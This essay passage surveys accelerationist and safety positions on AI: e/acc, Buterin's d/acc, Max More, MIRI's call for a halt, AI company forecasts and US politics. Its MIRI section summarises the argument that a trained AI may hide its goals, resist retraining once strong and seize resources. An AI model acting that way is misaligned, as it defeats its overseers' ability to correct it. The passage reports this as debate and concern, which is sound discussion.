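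The sharpest disagreement is about what happens to human beings. Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This is unfair, since many transhumanists hoped to be uploaded. The difference is that a transhumanist who uploads wants to survive as the same person, whereas Jezos and bayeslord mainly wanted intelligence to spread, whoever or whatever had it. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes their aim as humanity's extinction and replacement by machines. They would reject the word "extinction", but they compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. The nearest precedent is Yudkowsky's argument in 2000 that dying to create something better might be a goal all of humanity could share.

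Andreessen doesn't go that far. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) points to his belief in a coming intelligence takeoff, but Andreessen expects it to expand people's own abilities. He insists that the techno-capital machine works for us. One section of the manifesto is titled "Becoming Technological Supermen", a theme he took from Friedrich Nietzsche, whom More also liked to quote. On this point Andreessen is closer to the Extropians than to the e/acc founders he praised.

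### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that most technology had been very good for people and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet.

Vitalik Buterin proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc: speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He argued that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without a powerful central authority, so societies can stay safe and free. His proposal is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but with more distrust of governments.

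The weak point, as Buterin recognised, is superintelligence, which might get through any defence people could build beforehand. In January 2025 he suggested that if stronger measures became necessary, governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from three international bodies, and would stop working without it. This is an unusual proposal from a self-described accelerationist, and Andreessen would presumably oppose it.

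### Max More on AI risk

More himself has sided with speed, though less fiercely than Andreessen. In "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" (2023), he argued that fear of AI had crowded out its benefits. The futurist David Wood (2023), a sympathetic reader, replied that More had reduced the choice to stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying to get the benefits. The complaint is fair, since one can build AI that helps find drugs while forbidding AI that redesigns itself.

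More has also come to doubt the intelligence explosion. In 2025 he began a "Singularity Series" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". He argued that economic, social, organisational and psychological obstacles would slow progress, making it a surge rather than an explosion, and that human-level AI wouldn't automatically lead to superintelligence.

If he is right, AI is less dangerous than Yudkowsky thinks. But the same obstacles would slow cures for ageing, so building AI a year sooner might save fewer lives than More hopes.

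On 9 January 2026, Max More, Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated AI online, nearly thirty years after they argued on the Extropians' list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More said that everyone alive is dying and that AI could help, so not building it is also a risk. Others preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-certainty. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty that committed the United States and China to being prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would count that as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Vita-More told the others that they were not aligned, although they had known each other for decades.

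### MIRI's call for a halt

The organisation with the best-documented descent from the Extropians' mailing list now opposes accelerating AI. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, which he meant as a kind of compliment. The next month, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs in a *Time* article that was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

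MIRI changed its strategy that year for two reasons. Its leaders had lost hope in a technical solution, and Nate Soares had already written in 2020 that their main research push had "largely failed". They were also surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after seeing ChatGPT. They thought an international agreement was very unlikely, but every other plan looked worse. If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose one later. Yudkowsky was now trying to change politics across the world, though he had once thought politics a poor use of effort.

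In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody designs a modern AI the way an engineer designs a bridge. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they can't tell from those numbers what its goals are. The system may end up with drives that produced good behaviour in training but produce different behaviour when it has more options. Evolution, for instance, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but they later invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would take the resources it wanted, and that people wouldn't get a chance to correct the mistake and try again.

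Critics answer that developers, unlike evolution, test their systems and retrain them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist or to hide its goals. Both points seem partly right, so the book makes a strong case that developers can't be confident of surviving a superintelligence, but a weaker one for the near-certainty in its title. In the January debate, others hoped that today's opaque systems would help to build a more transparent successor. That would answer much of the book's argument, but companies have no strong reason to wait for it.

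*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) suggests that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's technical governance team drafted a treaty the same year, and MIRI now asks for a "collectively enforced moratorium" for as long as necessary.

Soares and Yudkowsky don't want the halt to last for ever. They think people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to align a superhuman AI. They want humanity to enhance its own intelligence first, for example by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Soares adds that enhancement carries much less risk, and that regulators could more easily judge whether it had worked.

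So the most determined opponents of speed still hold one of the oldest transhumanist aims. Their plan also resembles one Wei Dai proposed in 2004 as an alternative to their own project. Its main difficulty is how long it would take. Researchers finished a full map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, only in 2024, and a human brain has roughly 86 billion. Embryo selection is available now, but its gains are small, and the children would need two or three decades to become researchers. The halt might therefore have to last a generation or more.

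Some people outside MIRI want something narrower. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the ban would not affect ordinary AI. He adds that most of its loudest opponents think superintelligence is more than a few years away, and if they are right, the ban would have almost no effect on them in the meantime.

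### The promises of AI companies

The heads of the leading AI companies now make predictions once found on transhumanist mailing lists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He thought this could eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years, after which people might reach "escape velocity", a term Aubrey de Grey had popularised. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, perhaps in the next decade or so.

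Altman has put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to people's lives. In June 2025 he published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which begins: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

These forecasts are more cautious than they sound. Amodei wrote at length about what would slow an AI scientist down, including experiments that take a fixed time and the need for clinical trials. Like de Grey's dates, the forecasts also depend on treatments that nobody has yet shown to work in people. Unlike Andreessen, all three men signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They are building AI despite believing, as Vernor Vinge did, in its danger as well as its promise.

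### Acceleration in politics

Accelerationists gained political power in January 2025. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July the administration published its plan for AI, titled "Winning the Race".

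Officials justified all this with jobs and competition with China, and hardly ever with immortality or the will of the universe. Vinge had made the argument from competition earlier, and now a government that could act on it was making it too.

Congress was less keen. Republican leaders proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal on 1 July 2025. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court instead.

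The industry also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, about as much as de Grey had wanted for a year of research on mice. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill to make leading developers publish safety plans. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

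The push for faster technology has not become popular, even though its supporters have money and political office. Polls show that far more Americans think AI is developing too fast than too slowly, and many worry about where it is heading. Respondents may not think about this often, and few people choose a candidate over it, but the Senate vote suggests that politicians have noticed the concern.

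The Catholic Church has also entered the argument. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. The transhumanist who reviewed the January debate for Mindplex instead wants people to treat AIs as part of humanity and as our "mind children".
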